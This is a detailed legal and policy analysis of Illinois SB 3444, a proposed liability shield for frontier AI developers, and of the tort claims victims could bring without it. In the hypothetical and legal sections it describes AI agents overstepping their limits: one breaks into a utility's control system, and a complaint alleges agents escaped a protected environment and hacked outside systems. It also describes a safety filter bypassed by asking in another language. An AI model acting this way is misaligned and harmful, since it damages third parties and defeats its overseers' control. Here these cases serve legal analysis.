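# The debate over shielding AI developers from liability for catastrophic harm in Illinois SB 3444

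## The bill, the companies and the legal terms

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would have shielded the developer of a "frontier model" from liability when the model contributed to "critical harm", unless the developer had caused that harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million of computing to train, and critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property losses. To qualify, the developer would have had to publish a safety and security protocol explaining how it tests for, limits and responds to such harms, follow that protocol up to the model's release, and publish a transparency report summarizing the model's safety assessments.

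SB 3444 did not pass. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, backed it. Anthropic, which makes the rival assistant Claude, opposed it, even though the bill would probably have protected Anthropic too. According to PPC Land (2026), the magazine Wired judged that the bill's thresholds would likely cover OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI disavowed the liability clause in May, according to *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), and in July the state enacted a different law, SB 315 (Capitol News Illinois, 2026).

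Most of the argument over SB 3444 depends on a few legal terms, which are easier to understand in a road accident than in a dispute about AI.

### Five terms and one delivery van

Tort law is the law under which injured people sue those who wrongfully harmed them. If a bakery's delivery van fails to stop at a crossing and breaks a pedestrian's leg, tort law determines whether the bakery has to cover the pedestrian's hospital bills and two months of lost wages. Much of it is common law, which judges have built up case by case, so it can apply to a new technology before any legislature has written a statute about it. Families suing over chatbots are already relying on it, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan told Illinois senators in April, according to *Amid artificial intelligence explosion, lawmakers debate best path to regulate* (Schweikert, 2026).

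The pedestrian's usual claim would be negligence: the bakery failed to take the care that a reasonable party would have taken. Pensyl (2026), in *Testimony of Meghan Pensyl*, explained this to the same senators using drivers and pedestrians. A driver has a legal duty of care, and the test is whether the driver took reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, given their role, expertise and resources. Suppose careful delivery firms inspect their brakes every six months and the bakery had not inspected its brakes for nearly two years. The pedestrian would have a good case, because they need to show only that a reasonable owner would have checked the brakes, not that this owner knew they were bad.

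Recklessness requires more than carelessness. The owner must consciously disregard a serious and unjustified risk, so the owner's state of mind matters. An owner is reckless if the mechanic calls on Monday to warn that the brakes are about to fail and the owner sends the van out on Tuesday anyway. Recklessness is also harder to prove, because the evidence of what the mechanic said and who heard it is inside the bakery. An owner who never asks the mechanic anything is careless, but a court may have trouble calling that owner reckless. Intention goes further than recklessness and would mean that the driver aimed the van at the pedestrian.

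Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes even if it was not at fault. The bakery would pay even if it had its brakes serviced last week and they failed because of a hidden flaw in a hose. The law does not generally treat ordinary traffic accidents this way, but PPC Land cites oil spills and nuclear accidents as cases where it does. Pensyl, speaking for the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, adds product liability. A manufacturer can owe damages under it even after taking every reasonable precaution, and Pensyl calls it a poor fit for AI because so much depends on what the customer does with the system.

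SB 3444 contained a safe harbor, which is a type of liability shield. A liability shield stops injured people from recovering damages from a protected party, and a safe harbor gives a party that protection only if it meets stated conditions. For example, a statute might say that a bakery that posts a brake-maintenance plan on its website and follows it owes nothing to the people its vans injure, unless it acted recklessly or on purpose. Suppose the bakery's plan promises an inspection every two years, and a van's brakes fail in month 23, injuring a pedestrian. A jury might well find the two-year interval negligent, but the pedestrian still could not recover damages from the bakery, because it followed its plan and did not know that anything was wrong.

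| What the bakery did | Under a negligence rule | Under strict liability | Under a safe harbor like SB 3444's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took all reasonable care | Owes nothing | Pays | Owes nothing |
| Kept to its posted plan, but the plan was careless | Pays | Pays | Owes nothing |
| Knew the brakes were failing and sent the van out | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Hit the pedestrian on purpose | Pays | Pays | Pays |

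The safe harbor changes only the second row if the alternative is a negligence rule, but it changes the first row as well if the alternative is strict liability. How much SB 3444 would have taken from victims therefore depends partly on which rule courts would otherwise have applied to AI developers, a question courts have barely begun to address.

### From filing to the end of April

Senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, filed SB 3444 on February 4, 2026. According to the Illinois General Assembly's log, *SB3444* (2026), the Senate assigned the bill to the Executive Committee on February 17 and moved it the next day to the subcommittee on AI and Social Media, which Cunningham chaired. The log's only entries for the next seven weeks concern a deadline, which the Senate set for March 27 and then extended to April 24.

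The subcommittee took testimony by video on April 9 and 10. The notice for the first session, the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate AI and Social Media Hearing Details* (2026), listed 47 bills, including SB 3444, as subject matter for discussion and scheduled no votes on them. With that many bills to cover, senators probably gave each one little scrutiny.

Cunningham presented SB 3444 on the first afternoon. Cutinello (2026) described the measure as "an initiative of OpenAI" in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, which suggests the company brought the proposal to the senator rather than just endorsing an existing bill. The other proposals Cutinello described leaned toward more liability. Senator Sue Rezin, a Republican, had a bill to hold companies liable when a chatbot's wrong or dangerous information leads to physical or financial harm. Senator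 Rachel Ventura, a Democrat, wanted Illinois law to define AI as a product.

The bill became national news the same day, when Wired reported that OpenAI supported it. Caitlin Niedermeyer, of OpenAI's Global Affairs team, had testified in its favor. According to PPC Land's account of the Wired article, Niedermeyer warned against "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and argued that state laws can work if they lead toward harmonization with federal rules. Cutinello's report of the April 9 session does not mention Niedermeyer, who may have testified in writing or at another session.

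Anthropic commented publicly the following week. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state and local governments in the US, told Fortune that good transparency legislation should not give companies a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, April 17). Wired, which reported the story first, also said that Anthropic was lobbying Cunningham over the bill and that Governor JB Pritzker objected to giving companies a "full shield". Pritzker's view mattered particularly because he could veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes three fifths of each chamber.

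Both phrases slightly overstate the protection. Under SB 3444, a developer would have stayed liable if it acted recklessly or intentionally, or if it failed to meet the publishing conditions. But the bill would have removed liability for carelessness, which is usually the easiest kind of fault to prove.

By then the bill's sponsor, Cunningham, was backing away from the text. Politico reported on April 14 that Cunningham had written in an email that the bill might change before a vote, and that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include "sweeping liability relief for AI developers". PPC Land's account of the report also quotes the next part of the email, in which Cunningham wrote that "Illinois has a long history of holding corporations responsible for negligence" and added that this would not change for the AI industry. Yet the filed bill would have excused negligence by developers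 that met its conditions. Cunningham most likely saw the liability clause as an opening position and was ready to trade it away, but did not say in the email who had asked for the clause or what might replace it.

On April 24 the deadline moved again, to May 15. By then the negotiations had become private. OpenAI and Anthropic had hired lobbyists in Springfield, the state capital, and took part in the talks, according to *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026).

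### What the companies and their critics wanted

OpenAI wanted one set of safety rules across the country and saw state laws like this one as steps toward a federal standard. Its spokesperson Jamie Radice defended the bill in April as a way to reduce the risk of serious harm while still making the technology available to people and businesses in Illinois. The company also told Politico that it would work with states on a framework with penalties for non-compliance similar to those in California and New York. SB 3444 as filed set no such penalties, so a developer that published nothing would only have gone without the liability shield.

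Anthropic also wanted developers to publish safety plans, but as a legal duty that left their liability in place. It backed SB 3261, a bill from Democratic Senator Mary Edly-Allen. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026) would have required frontier developers and large chatbot providers to write, publish and comply with a public safety and child protection plan. Cutinello's summary gives the reporting deadlines as 15 days for a critical safety incident and 24 hours for one that posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Munis notes that the bill would also have made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

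The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that works on AI safety legislation, wanted regulation with no reduction in liability. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, told the April 9 hearing that at least seven families had sued AI companies after losing children to suicide. He also said that at least three leading developers had disclosed that their models might give novices meaningful help toward building biological weapons. Wisor told Wired that 90 percent of Illinois respondents in the group's own poll opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The poll is weak evidence because an advocacy group commissioned it on its own cause. The question, as Wisor described it, also asked about exemption in general and left out the bill's conditions, so the result reflects general attitudes in Illinois toward exempting AI companies more than opinion on safe harbors.

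Legal scholars supplied most of the detailed criticism. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, told Fortune that the approach was "pretty indefensible" because it gives developers near-total protection from liability for the most extreme events in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, objected to the fault standard, telling Fortune that the defendant's state of mind typically does not matter for highly dangerous activities. The normal rule for such activities would therefore be strict liability, but whether training a frontier model counts as one is contested.

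Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, called the bill a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". According to PPC Land, Bullock also suggested requiring AI companies to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to work out how large the risks are. Ramakrishnan, the Yale professor, told senators that tort suits "absolutely are not enough" as AI systems grow more powerful, but that they provide an essential basis for any later laws.

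The industry groups at the hearings mostly discussed other bills. Jarrett Catlin of TechNet, a technology trade association, warned that Illinois could become a "compliance outlier" that some companies would leave. Pensyl, whose trade group counted OpenAI among its members, asked for a single national law on frontier models and, for AI legislation generally, for enforcement by the attorney general alone. Pensyl did not ask for a shield, and told senators that the duty of care, which is central to negligence law, was a flexible standard that could promote responsible development. On the same day, Cunningham presented a bill to set aside ordinary negligence principles for the largest harms.

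## Which harms and which developers the bill would have protected

The Illinois General Assembly's log lists no amendments to SB 3444, so the text that Cunningham filed in February 2026 is the only version. Reporters often described a broader shield than the one in that text, mainly because they left out half of the definition of critical harm.

### What counted as a critical harm

Reporters included only the bill's size test, which is 100 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. The Illinois General Assembly's text also requires that a frontier model caused or "materially enabled" the harm in one of two ways. The first is the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is conduct by the model, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. The crime must require intent, recklessness or negligence, and soliciting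 or helping such a crime also counts.

A disaster that fits neither route is not a critical harm, however large it is. If a terrorist uses a model to make nerve gas and injures 200 commuters, the shield applies through the weapon route, even though a person directed the attack. If the terrorist instead uses the model to plan a train derailment that injures as many people, the attack involves no listed weapon and a person directs it, so the shield does not apply and the victims keep their ordinary claims against the developer.

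PPC Land's account gives the two routes correctly, but two other descriptions are wrong. Munis, writing in Fortune, described the protection as covering any harm above the size thresholds, including weapons cases, which would extend it to the derailment. Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, listed the use of AI to develop such a weapon as a third kind of critical harm, alongside mass casualties and property damage, which would mean that a weapon that injured nobody would qualify.

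The definition closely follows one in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the first version of New York's RAISE Act. The New York bill used the definition to set out the disasters that developers had to guard against, so broadening it would have given them more to do, whereas broadening it in SB 3444 would have given them more protection.

The Illinois text also differed from New York's in ways that could decide a case. New York counted autonomous conduct only if the equivalent crime required intent, recklessness or gross negligence. SB 3444 replaced gross negligence with "negligence", which covered more crimes and so shielded more harms. New York also excluded harm that a person inflicted with a model's help, unless the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was foreseeable, and better design or safeguards could reasonably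 have prevented or reduced the harm. SB 3444 omitted that limit. It narrowed the shield in one respect, by counting only damage to rights in property, where New York counted "money or property". A developer might therefore have struggled to get protection for a purely financial loss, such as $1 billion missing from bank accounts.

SB 3444 did not require the casualties to come from one event, but other state laws do. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which replaced the act's first version, counts only harm from a "single incident". The California State Assembly's analysis of that state's law, SB 53, gives the same limit, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports it for the law Illinois eventually passed.

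Suppose one model, acting on its own, contributes to 60 deaths in one year and 40 in the next, all in separate incidents. If a court added the deaths together, the bill would shield the developer from all 100 claims after the hundredth death, including claims by families who had a good case the year before. Courts traditionally give a narrow reading to statutes that take away common-law rights, so the families would probably win this point, but the drafters could have settled it by adding the words "single incident".

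### Which companies counted as developers

The bill defined a developer as any person or organization that had trained, or started to train, at least one frontier model. A model qualified if it passed either of two thresholds, 10^26 operations or $100 million of computing. Tolomia mentions only the cost threshold. New York's first version generally required a model to pass both.

Few companies would have qualified at first. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts the number of models above 10^26 operations at only a handful in mid-2026, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The liability shield would have extended to those models without further legislation.

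SB 3444's cost test is vague. New York measured the price of the computing for a model's final training run, at average cloud rates. SB 3444 has no such rule, and its cost test does not mention training, so a company could try to count abandoned training runs or the cost of running the model for customers. Companies would have had a reason to report a high figure, because a $110 million model could qualify for protection that a $90 million model might not, whereas they usually want to stay below a regulatory threshold.

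Elena Gurevich, an AI and intellectual property lawyer quoted by PPC Land, objected to another of SB 3444's definitions, which describes an AI model as a "component of a system". She argued that this wording leaves unclear who is responsible and might cover components that are not AI. Her objection probably matters little in practice, because the shield protects developers, whom the bill defines as persons or organizations, and hardly any ordinary software component will have taken 10^26 operations to train.

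### What a developer had to do

Section 10 would have protected a developer that met two publishing conditions and had not caused the critical harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill does not define recklessness or specify who must prove it. A party that claims an exemption usually has to show that it qualifies, which would put the burden on the developer. If a court put the burden on the victims, they would need the developer's internal records to prove recklessness.

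The first document, the safety and security protocol, had to include a high-level summary of seven things:

- how the developer tests for reasonably foreseeable critical harms
- the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model poses a critical risk, with examples of what it might do when a model reaches one
- its safeguards, and how it checks that they work
- whether and how it uses outside parties to assess the risks or the safeguards
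- its cybersecurity practices, including how it protects the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that training produces, which someone could copy to steal the model)
- how it will monitor for critical harm and respond, if it runs the model itself
- how it decides that a model presents new risks and needs further assessment

Most of these require a developer to describe something. A developer that never uses outside testers could have met the condition on outside parties by saying so. Unlike the first version of New York's bill, SB 3444 neither required the protocol to describe "reasonable" protections that would appropriately reduce the risk nor banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

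The developer had to publish the transparency report when it released the model. The report had to name the model, summarize the results of the assessments under the protocol, and list the steps the developer had taken to address any risks it found.

The developer would also have had to follow its own protocol, but only "prior to the release of the frontier model", so this duty would have ended when the public gained access. Suppose a protocol promises that staff will review suspicious conversations about dangerous pathogens, but three months after launch the developer stops the reviews because they cost too much. It has broken its published promise, yet it would keep the shield unless stopping the reviews was reckless.

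Both publishing conditions depend on a release, so it is unclear whether a developer could claim the shield if a model it used only internally escaped its control during testing. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), which Edly-Allen introduced as SB 3312 the day before Cunningham filed SB 3444, required large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally and to send the state regular summaries.

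SB 3312 also set civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that failed to publish or follow its safety framework. New York's first version set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 3444 had no penalty for a developer that published nothing. It counted only a false or misleading statement in a certificate that some developers would have had to file with the attorney general as a violation, and it set no penalty for that either.

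### How a developer could qualify with less

Neither publishing condition applied if the developer did not "reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it had already evaluated. Developers would not have had to write a new report for every small update. But nobody outside the company had to agree that an update was small, and the developer did not have to record its reasons.

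A developer could not have used this waiver for an endless series of small upgrades, because it had to compare each new model with one it had evaluated. If it evaluated version 5.0 but not 5.1 or 5.2, it would have to compare 5.3 with 5.0. However, the earlier model only had to be evaluated "in a manner substantially similar to this Act". Read literally, that might let a developer evaluate 5.0 in private, publish nothing, and still claim the shield for 5.1.

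A developer could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety rules made under Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act. The obvious candidate is the voluntary code of practice described in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. SB 3444 required a developer to agree to be bound by the rules but did not make following them a condition of qualifying.

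The federal option was an agreement giving a US agency access to the developer's models for research and evaluation. Most of the main developers already had similar agreements. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* dates OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to August 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the center's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. SB 3444 also required the agreement to let the government release information about its evaluations of publicly released models, so whether these agreements would have qualified depends on their terms.

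The EU and federal options were alternatives to the bill's ordinary publishing conditions, and were easier to meet. A developer that used either option had to have "produced" a protocol similar to the bill's, but it did not clearly have to publish it, and it could skip the transparency report. Cutinello's report of the April hearing instead describes the two options as requirements.

Under Section 25, a developer could also qualify for the liability shield by complying with another state's "substantially similar" framework. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), and it already required the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. An Illinois court would probably have accepted SB 53 as substantially similar. In that case, those developers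 could have gained SB 3444's protection by complying with a law that already applied to them.

Under SB 3444, developers that published could redact both documents to protect model security, trade secrets and "proprietary information". SB 3312 also allowed redactions, but a developer had to describe and justify them and keep the hidden material for five years. SB 3444 imposed none of these duties and gave no official the right to see the unredacted documents.

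The EU and federal options also create the bill's most serious ambiguity. A developer that used one of them "shall be deemed to have complied with subsection (a)", which contains both the publishing conditions and the fault test. Under a literal reading, a developer that had signed the EU code would keep the shield even if it had been reckless. The waiver for small updates gives this reading some support. It refers only to "paragraphs (1) and (2)", the publishing conditions, so the drafters evidently could exclude the fault test when they meant to.

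Even so, a court would probably have kept the fault test, because courts try to avoid absurd results. A company can comply with a duty to publish, but it makes little sense to say a company "complied" by signing a code if it recklessly caused mass deaths. Section 25 has the same flaw, since it treats a developer that complies with a similar state law as complying with the whole Act.

### Five invented cases

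In each of these cases, the developer was careless but not reckless, and it met the publishing conditions.

| What happened | Large enough? | Route | Does the shield apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker uses the model to make a bioweapon, with 300 casualties | Yes | Weapon | Yes |
| The same attack, with 60 casualties | No, unless property damage reaches $1 billion | Weapon | No |
| An AI agent acting alone does $1.5 billion of damage | Yes | Autonomy, if a person would have committed a crime | Probably |
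| Criminals direct a cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage | Yes, if the losses count as property damage | Apparently neither | Probably not |
| A business deploys the model, which acts alone and injures 150 people | Yes | Autonomy, if a person would have committed a crime | Probably for the developer, but not for the business |

If a bioweapon attack caused 300 casualties, the victims could not recover damages from the developer, even if they proved that ordinary testing would have caught the danger. They could still sue the attacker, who is unlikely to have the money. To win a negligence claim against the developer, they would have to show that the model contributed to the attack, but evidence that it "materially enabled" the attack would also help prove that the shield applies.

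If a developer's carelessness contributed to a bioweapon attack with 60 casualties, the developer would still be open to ordinary negligence claims under the bill. California and New York would both treat the attack as a catastrophe, because their thresholds are more than 50 people.

The number of casualties may also change after the first lawsuits. Suppose 60 people fall seriously ill in the first week and another 45 over the following month. The developer could then argue that the shield had removed the claims of families who sued in the first week. SB 3444 had no rule on when to count casualties and no definition of "serious injury".

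In a hypothetical case, a company tells an AI agent to cut its electricity costs. With nobody checking its steps, the agent breaks into the local utility's control system and wrecks $1.5 billion of equipment. SB 3444's provision on autonomous AI conduct would probably apply, because a person who did this would have committed a crime.

If the agent had instead wrecked the equipment through a mistake that nobody would blame a person for, there would have been no comparable human crime, and the bill would not have shielded the developer. The developer would therefore have had a reason to argue that its own model's conduct would have been criminal if a person had done the same thing. A court would also have had to decide how to judge the intent of software, and whether an employee who approved every 200th action had intervened in a "meaningful" way.

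In a human-directed cyberattack, a gang might ask the model to write malicious code, then choose the targets and launch the attack itself. The victims should keep their claims against the developer, because the gang used no weapon listed in the bill and was in charge throughout.

The developer's best reply relies on the words "aiding and abetting". A programmer who wrote the gang's code would be guilty of helping it, and the model wrote the code by itself. This argument is weak because the gang's instructions are human intervention. Accepting it would also extend the autonomy route to almost every crime that a model assists, and make the weapon route almost unnecessary, since helping someone build a bioweapon is aiding a crime too. An attack would be much harder to classify if a person named the target and an agent did everything else.

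A chemical company that has never trained a frontier model might rent one to run a plant. If the model, acting alone, overrode a safety valve and injured 150 people, the company could not qualify for the shield, whatever it published, because it is not a developer. If the bill's provision on autonomous conduct by a model applied, the developer would be protected and the victims would have to sue the chemical company, which may know far less than the developer about the model's weaknesses.

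The company might then try to recover part of what it paid from the developer. SB 3444 has no clause on whether that would count as holding the developer liable. Another bill from the same session, the *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act*, distinguished developers from businesses that deploy AI systems. A deploying business would be liable as a developer if it substantially changed the product, or if it caused the harm by intentionally misusing the product against the terms of an express warranty.

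A business that adapts a model might claim the shield itself. SB 3312 counted a company as a frontier developer only if it used, or intended to use, enough computing to meet the threshold. SB 3444 had no such wording, so a company that spent $10,000 adjusting a downloaded frontier model could argue that it had "trained" one.

### Which lawsuits the shield would have stopped

Under Section 10, a developer "shall not be held liable" for critical harms. That plainly covers injured people's suits for damages, but it is less clear whether it covers suits by the state. After the attack with 300 casualties, Illinois might spend hundreds of millions of dollars on hospitals and decontamination, then sue the developer to recover the money. The developer could point out that the wording has no exception for such a suit. The state could reply that legislators would have said so explicitly if they meant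 to give up the state's own claims. Both versions of New York's law avoid this problem by leaving existing rights and remedies intact.

A request for a court order to take a model offline raises a similar question, because such an order does not award damages.

SB 3444 also has no clause on where the harm must happen. An Illinois statute cannot change Indiana's tort law, so if an attack injured people in both states, their rights against the developer might depend on which state's law the court applied. The Indiana casualties might still count toward the 100 needed to bar the Illinois victims' claims.

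The whole Act would have stopped applying once the federal government adopted "overlapping requirements" for developers of frontier models. Those requirements would not have had to shield developers from liability, so a modest federal reporting rule might have been enough to restore full liability in Illinois. The bill had no rule for a disaster that happened before the federal requirements were adopted but reached court afterward.

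## What victims could claim without the bill

SB 3444 would have deprived victims only of claims they could have won without it. During the debate, Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project said that common-law liability already gives developers a powerful incentive, while Wired called liability for an AI catastrophe an open question. These two views are easier to judge with a particular victim in mind.

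Suppose one of the 200 commuters injured in the nerve-gas attack described earlier spends six weeks in hospital. The developer built a filter to block questions about chemical weapons but tested it only in English, and the attacker got the model's help by asking in Portuguese. The attacker is in prison and has no money, so the commuter sues the developer in an Illinois court.

### The negligence claim, step by step

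The commuter must first show that the developer owed them a duty of care. In Simpkins v. CSX Transportation (2012), the Illinois Supreme Court restated the general rule that people must guard against injuries that are a reasonably probable and foreseeable result of their acts. Judges also weigh how likely the injury was, how hard it would be to prevent, and the consequences of making the defendant prevent it.

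Illinois law is much more lenient toward people who only fail to stop someone else's crime. In Iseberg v. Gross (2007), a man's business associates knew he had threatened a lawyer but did not tell the lawyer. The man later shot and blinded the lawyer, and the court held that the associates had no duty to warn him. The commuter should therefore sue over the developer's own act of releasing a model with a weak filter, rather than over its failure to report the attacker to the police. That claim would probably survive this step. Leading developers would struggle to argue that a chemical attack was unforeseeable, given what they have disclosed about biological weapons.

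The commuter must next prove breach, and has a fairly strong case. People use these models in dozens of languages, and testing a filter in more than one takes little effort. If rival developers routinely did so, a jury would probably find the omission careless. But there is no settled standard for testing a frontier model, and the developer's experts would point out that no filter stops everything. If the lapse were less obvious, the two sides' experts might disagree about what a reasonable developer would have done.

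Factual cause is harder to prove. The commuter must show that the attack would probably not have happened if the developer had taken proper care. Suppose the evidence suggests that an attacker facing a working filter would still have had a 30 percent chance of making the gas, using textbooks or another company's model. The commuter wins on this point, because the filter would probably have prevented the attack. If the chance was 70 percent, the commuter loses, even though the developer's carelessness made the attack more likely. Illinois courts also ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the injury, which helps when several causes combine, but the commuter would still need evidence of what the model contributed. A claim over a weapon is most likely to fail on factual cause, especially if the attacker could have downloaded a free model with similar abilities.

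The developer's last argument would be that the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation, but Illinois courts do not treat every crime that way. In Ney v. Yellow Cab Co. (1954), a driver left a taxi unattended with the key in it, and a thief stole it and hit another car. The Illinois Supreme Court held the cab company liable because a jury could find the theft and the collision foreseeable. The commuter can argue that the attack was foreseeable too, since a weapons filter exists because somebody might try to build a weapon.

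Fifty years later, in City of Chicago v. Beretta U.S.A. Corp. (2004), the same court rejected the city's public-nuisance suit against gun makers and dealers. It reasoned in part that the harm came from many crimes committed by people the companies did not control. The commuter's case concerns one attack and one identifiable lapse, so it looks somewhat closer to the taxi case than to the gun case. A judge could still disagree and end the case before trial.

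The plaintiff in Ney also had a traffic statute that barred drivers from leaving the key in an unattended car, but the commuter has no comparable rule about chemical-weapons filters. A later plaintiff might try to use SB 315, the law Illinois enacted instead of SB 3444, as evidence of what careful developers do. But LegiScan's *IL SB0315* notes that the act creates no private right of action, so a victim could not sue simply because a developer had violated it.

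A victim can have a reasonable chance of proving each element of a claim and still probably lose. If the commuter had a 70 percent chance on each of duty, breach, factual cause and legal cause, and the chances were independent, the chance of proving all four would be about 24 percent. A developer facing $1 billion in such claims would still expect to pay about $240 million. This is the strongest argument for Woodside's view, though the expected payout may or may not change the developer's behavior.

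### When the model acts alone

A negligence claim is easier if no criminal was involved. In the earlier example of the AI agent that wrecks a utility's equipment, the utility can trace the damage directly to the agent. The utility would still have to show that better testing or monitoring would have stopped the agent, and the developer would probably blame the company that deployed it.

Foreseeability is also becoming easier to prove. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), lawyers for four nonprofits allege that hundreds of AI agents escaped a protected environment at OpenAI in July 2026 and hacked another company's online platform, and that OpenAI took days to discover this. They also allege that agents tried to break into a university's digital library and gained unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database.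 The nonprofits want a court order rather than damages, and their allegations are unproven. But if a plaintiff proves even some of these incidents, a developer can hardly argue in a later case that nobody could have foreseen an agent breaking into a computer system.

Many people who lost money in the blackout would recover nothing. After river water flooded the tunnels under downtown Chicago in 1992, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that businesses could not use negligence law to recover lost revenue if they had suffered no injury or property damage. The utility could therefore claim for its wrecked equipment, but a shop that merely closed for a week probably could not claim for its lost sales, with or without SB 3444.

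### Whether a model is a product

The commuter could sue under product liability without proving that the developer was careless. Illinois has imposed strict liability for unreasonably dangerous products since 1965. The commuter would have to show that the model was a product, that it was defective when it left the developer's control, and that the defect caused the injury.

*Illinois Widens Reach of Product Liability for a New Generation of Products* (Warnick, 2026) reports that technology companies have long relied on the view that software is a service. If that view is right, ordinary negligence rules apply. The Illinois Supreme Court does not appear to have decided whether AI is a product or a service. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law defines a product mainly as a tangible object, but also includes other things that people distribute and use in a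 similar way. A model that customers download fits that definition more easily than one they use through a website.

The most useful ruling for the commuter is from Garcia v. Character Technologies, a Florida case in which a mother sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of her case to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, rather than claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations, and found that the mother had adequately alleged a duty of care. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered causation and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning. The ruling does not bind Illinois judges, but its distinction between design and ideas is one they could workably apply.

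The commuter could base a product claim on the filter, which is part of the design, rather than on the chemistry in the model's answers. The commuter would still have to prove a defect. A model that answers a chemistry question correctly has worked in the ordinary sense, so the commuter would have to show that, without a better filter, the model's risks outweighed its benefits. The evidence would be much the same as in the negligence case. Factual cause would be just as hard to prove, and the attacker's misuse would still have to be foreseeable. The product claim is worth adding, but it would probably fail in most cases where negligence failed.

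Several bills before the Illinois legislature could have settled whether AI is a product. House Bill 5044, which went furthest, would have declared chatbots to be products and made their providers strictly liable for the harm they cause. It was based on model legislation by EPIC (2026), a privacy advocacy group, whose counsel Kara Williams testified for the bill in May. Warnick adds that harmed users could have recovered attorney's fees, which would make smaller claims worth bringing. Warnick describes these remedies as belonging to users, so it is unclear whether a bystander like the commuter could have claimed them. The House sent the bill back to its Rules Committee, which usually means that a bill has stalled.

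Illinois Senate Bill 3590, the *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act*, was much milder than its title suggests. It would have made a developer liable only if it failed to take reasonable care, a standard close to ordinary negligence. A plaintiff alleging a bad design would also have had to prove that the developer knew or should have known of the danger, and that a practical alternative existed.

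The bill's wording could have made such a claim almost impossible to win. The bill lists careless design, inadequate warnings and a broken express warranty, joined by "and", so a literal reading requires all three. The commuter could not meet that test because they never saw a warranty. Another clause requires the plaintiff to prove that the developer "accounted for" foreseeable misuse, though the drafters presumably meant "failed to account for". The bill would have left existing common-law claims in place except where they directly conflicted with it, so the commuter could have tried those instead.

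SB 3590 also gave companies legal protection for documented safety work, but less than SB 3444 did. If a company tested and audited its system in line with industry best practice, reduced foreseeable risks as far as possible and met several disclosure duties, a court would presume that its product was not defective. The plaintiff could rebut that presumption with evidence. Warnick incorrectly describes it as a presumption that the product is defective if the company did not do the testing. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), introduced by Ventura as SB 3502, has the same operative text under a different title.

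### Whether frontier AI is abnormally dangerous

Lior's objection to the bill's fault standard is correct for activities that courts have already classified as abnormally dangerous, such as blasting. Courts have not so far classified training or releasing a frontier model that way.

When Illinois judges decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, they consider how likely and how severe the harm is, whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits its location, and whether its value to the community outweighs its dangers. Frontier AI could cause severe harm, and only a few companies train such models, but its value to the community weighs against a victim's claim. The main question is whether reasonable care can make it safe, and AI experts disagree about that.

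Courts applying Illinois law have been reluctant to extend strict liability to more activities. In Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid (1990), thousands of gallons of a toxic chemical leaked from a rail car near Chicago. A federal appeals court refused to hold the chemical's manufacturer strictly liable for shipping it, because careful handling could have prevented the leak and negligence law was enough to deal with carelessness. In Miller v. Civil Constructors (1995), an Illinois appellate court took a similar view of target practice after a stray bullet injured a man.

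Under this reasoning, the commuter's negligence claim would weaken the strict liability claim. The more convincingly the commuter shows that a few simple tests would have prevented the attack, the harder it is to argue that reasonable care could not have prevented it. Strict liability would matter most to a victim who could not point to such a failure, for example if a well-tested agent suddenly behaved in a way that nobody yet understands. Even that victim's claim would probably fail in the first courts to hear it, since judges tend to leave large expansions of strict liability to legislatures.

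### What the pending lawsuits have decided

Current lawsuits test many of the same doctrines. SB 3444 would not have covered the harms in the suits over shootings or self-harm, because there were too few casualties and the harms did not arise in either of the two ways the bill specified.

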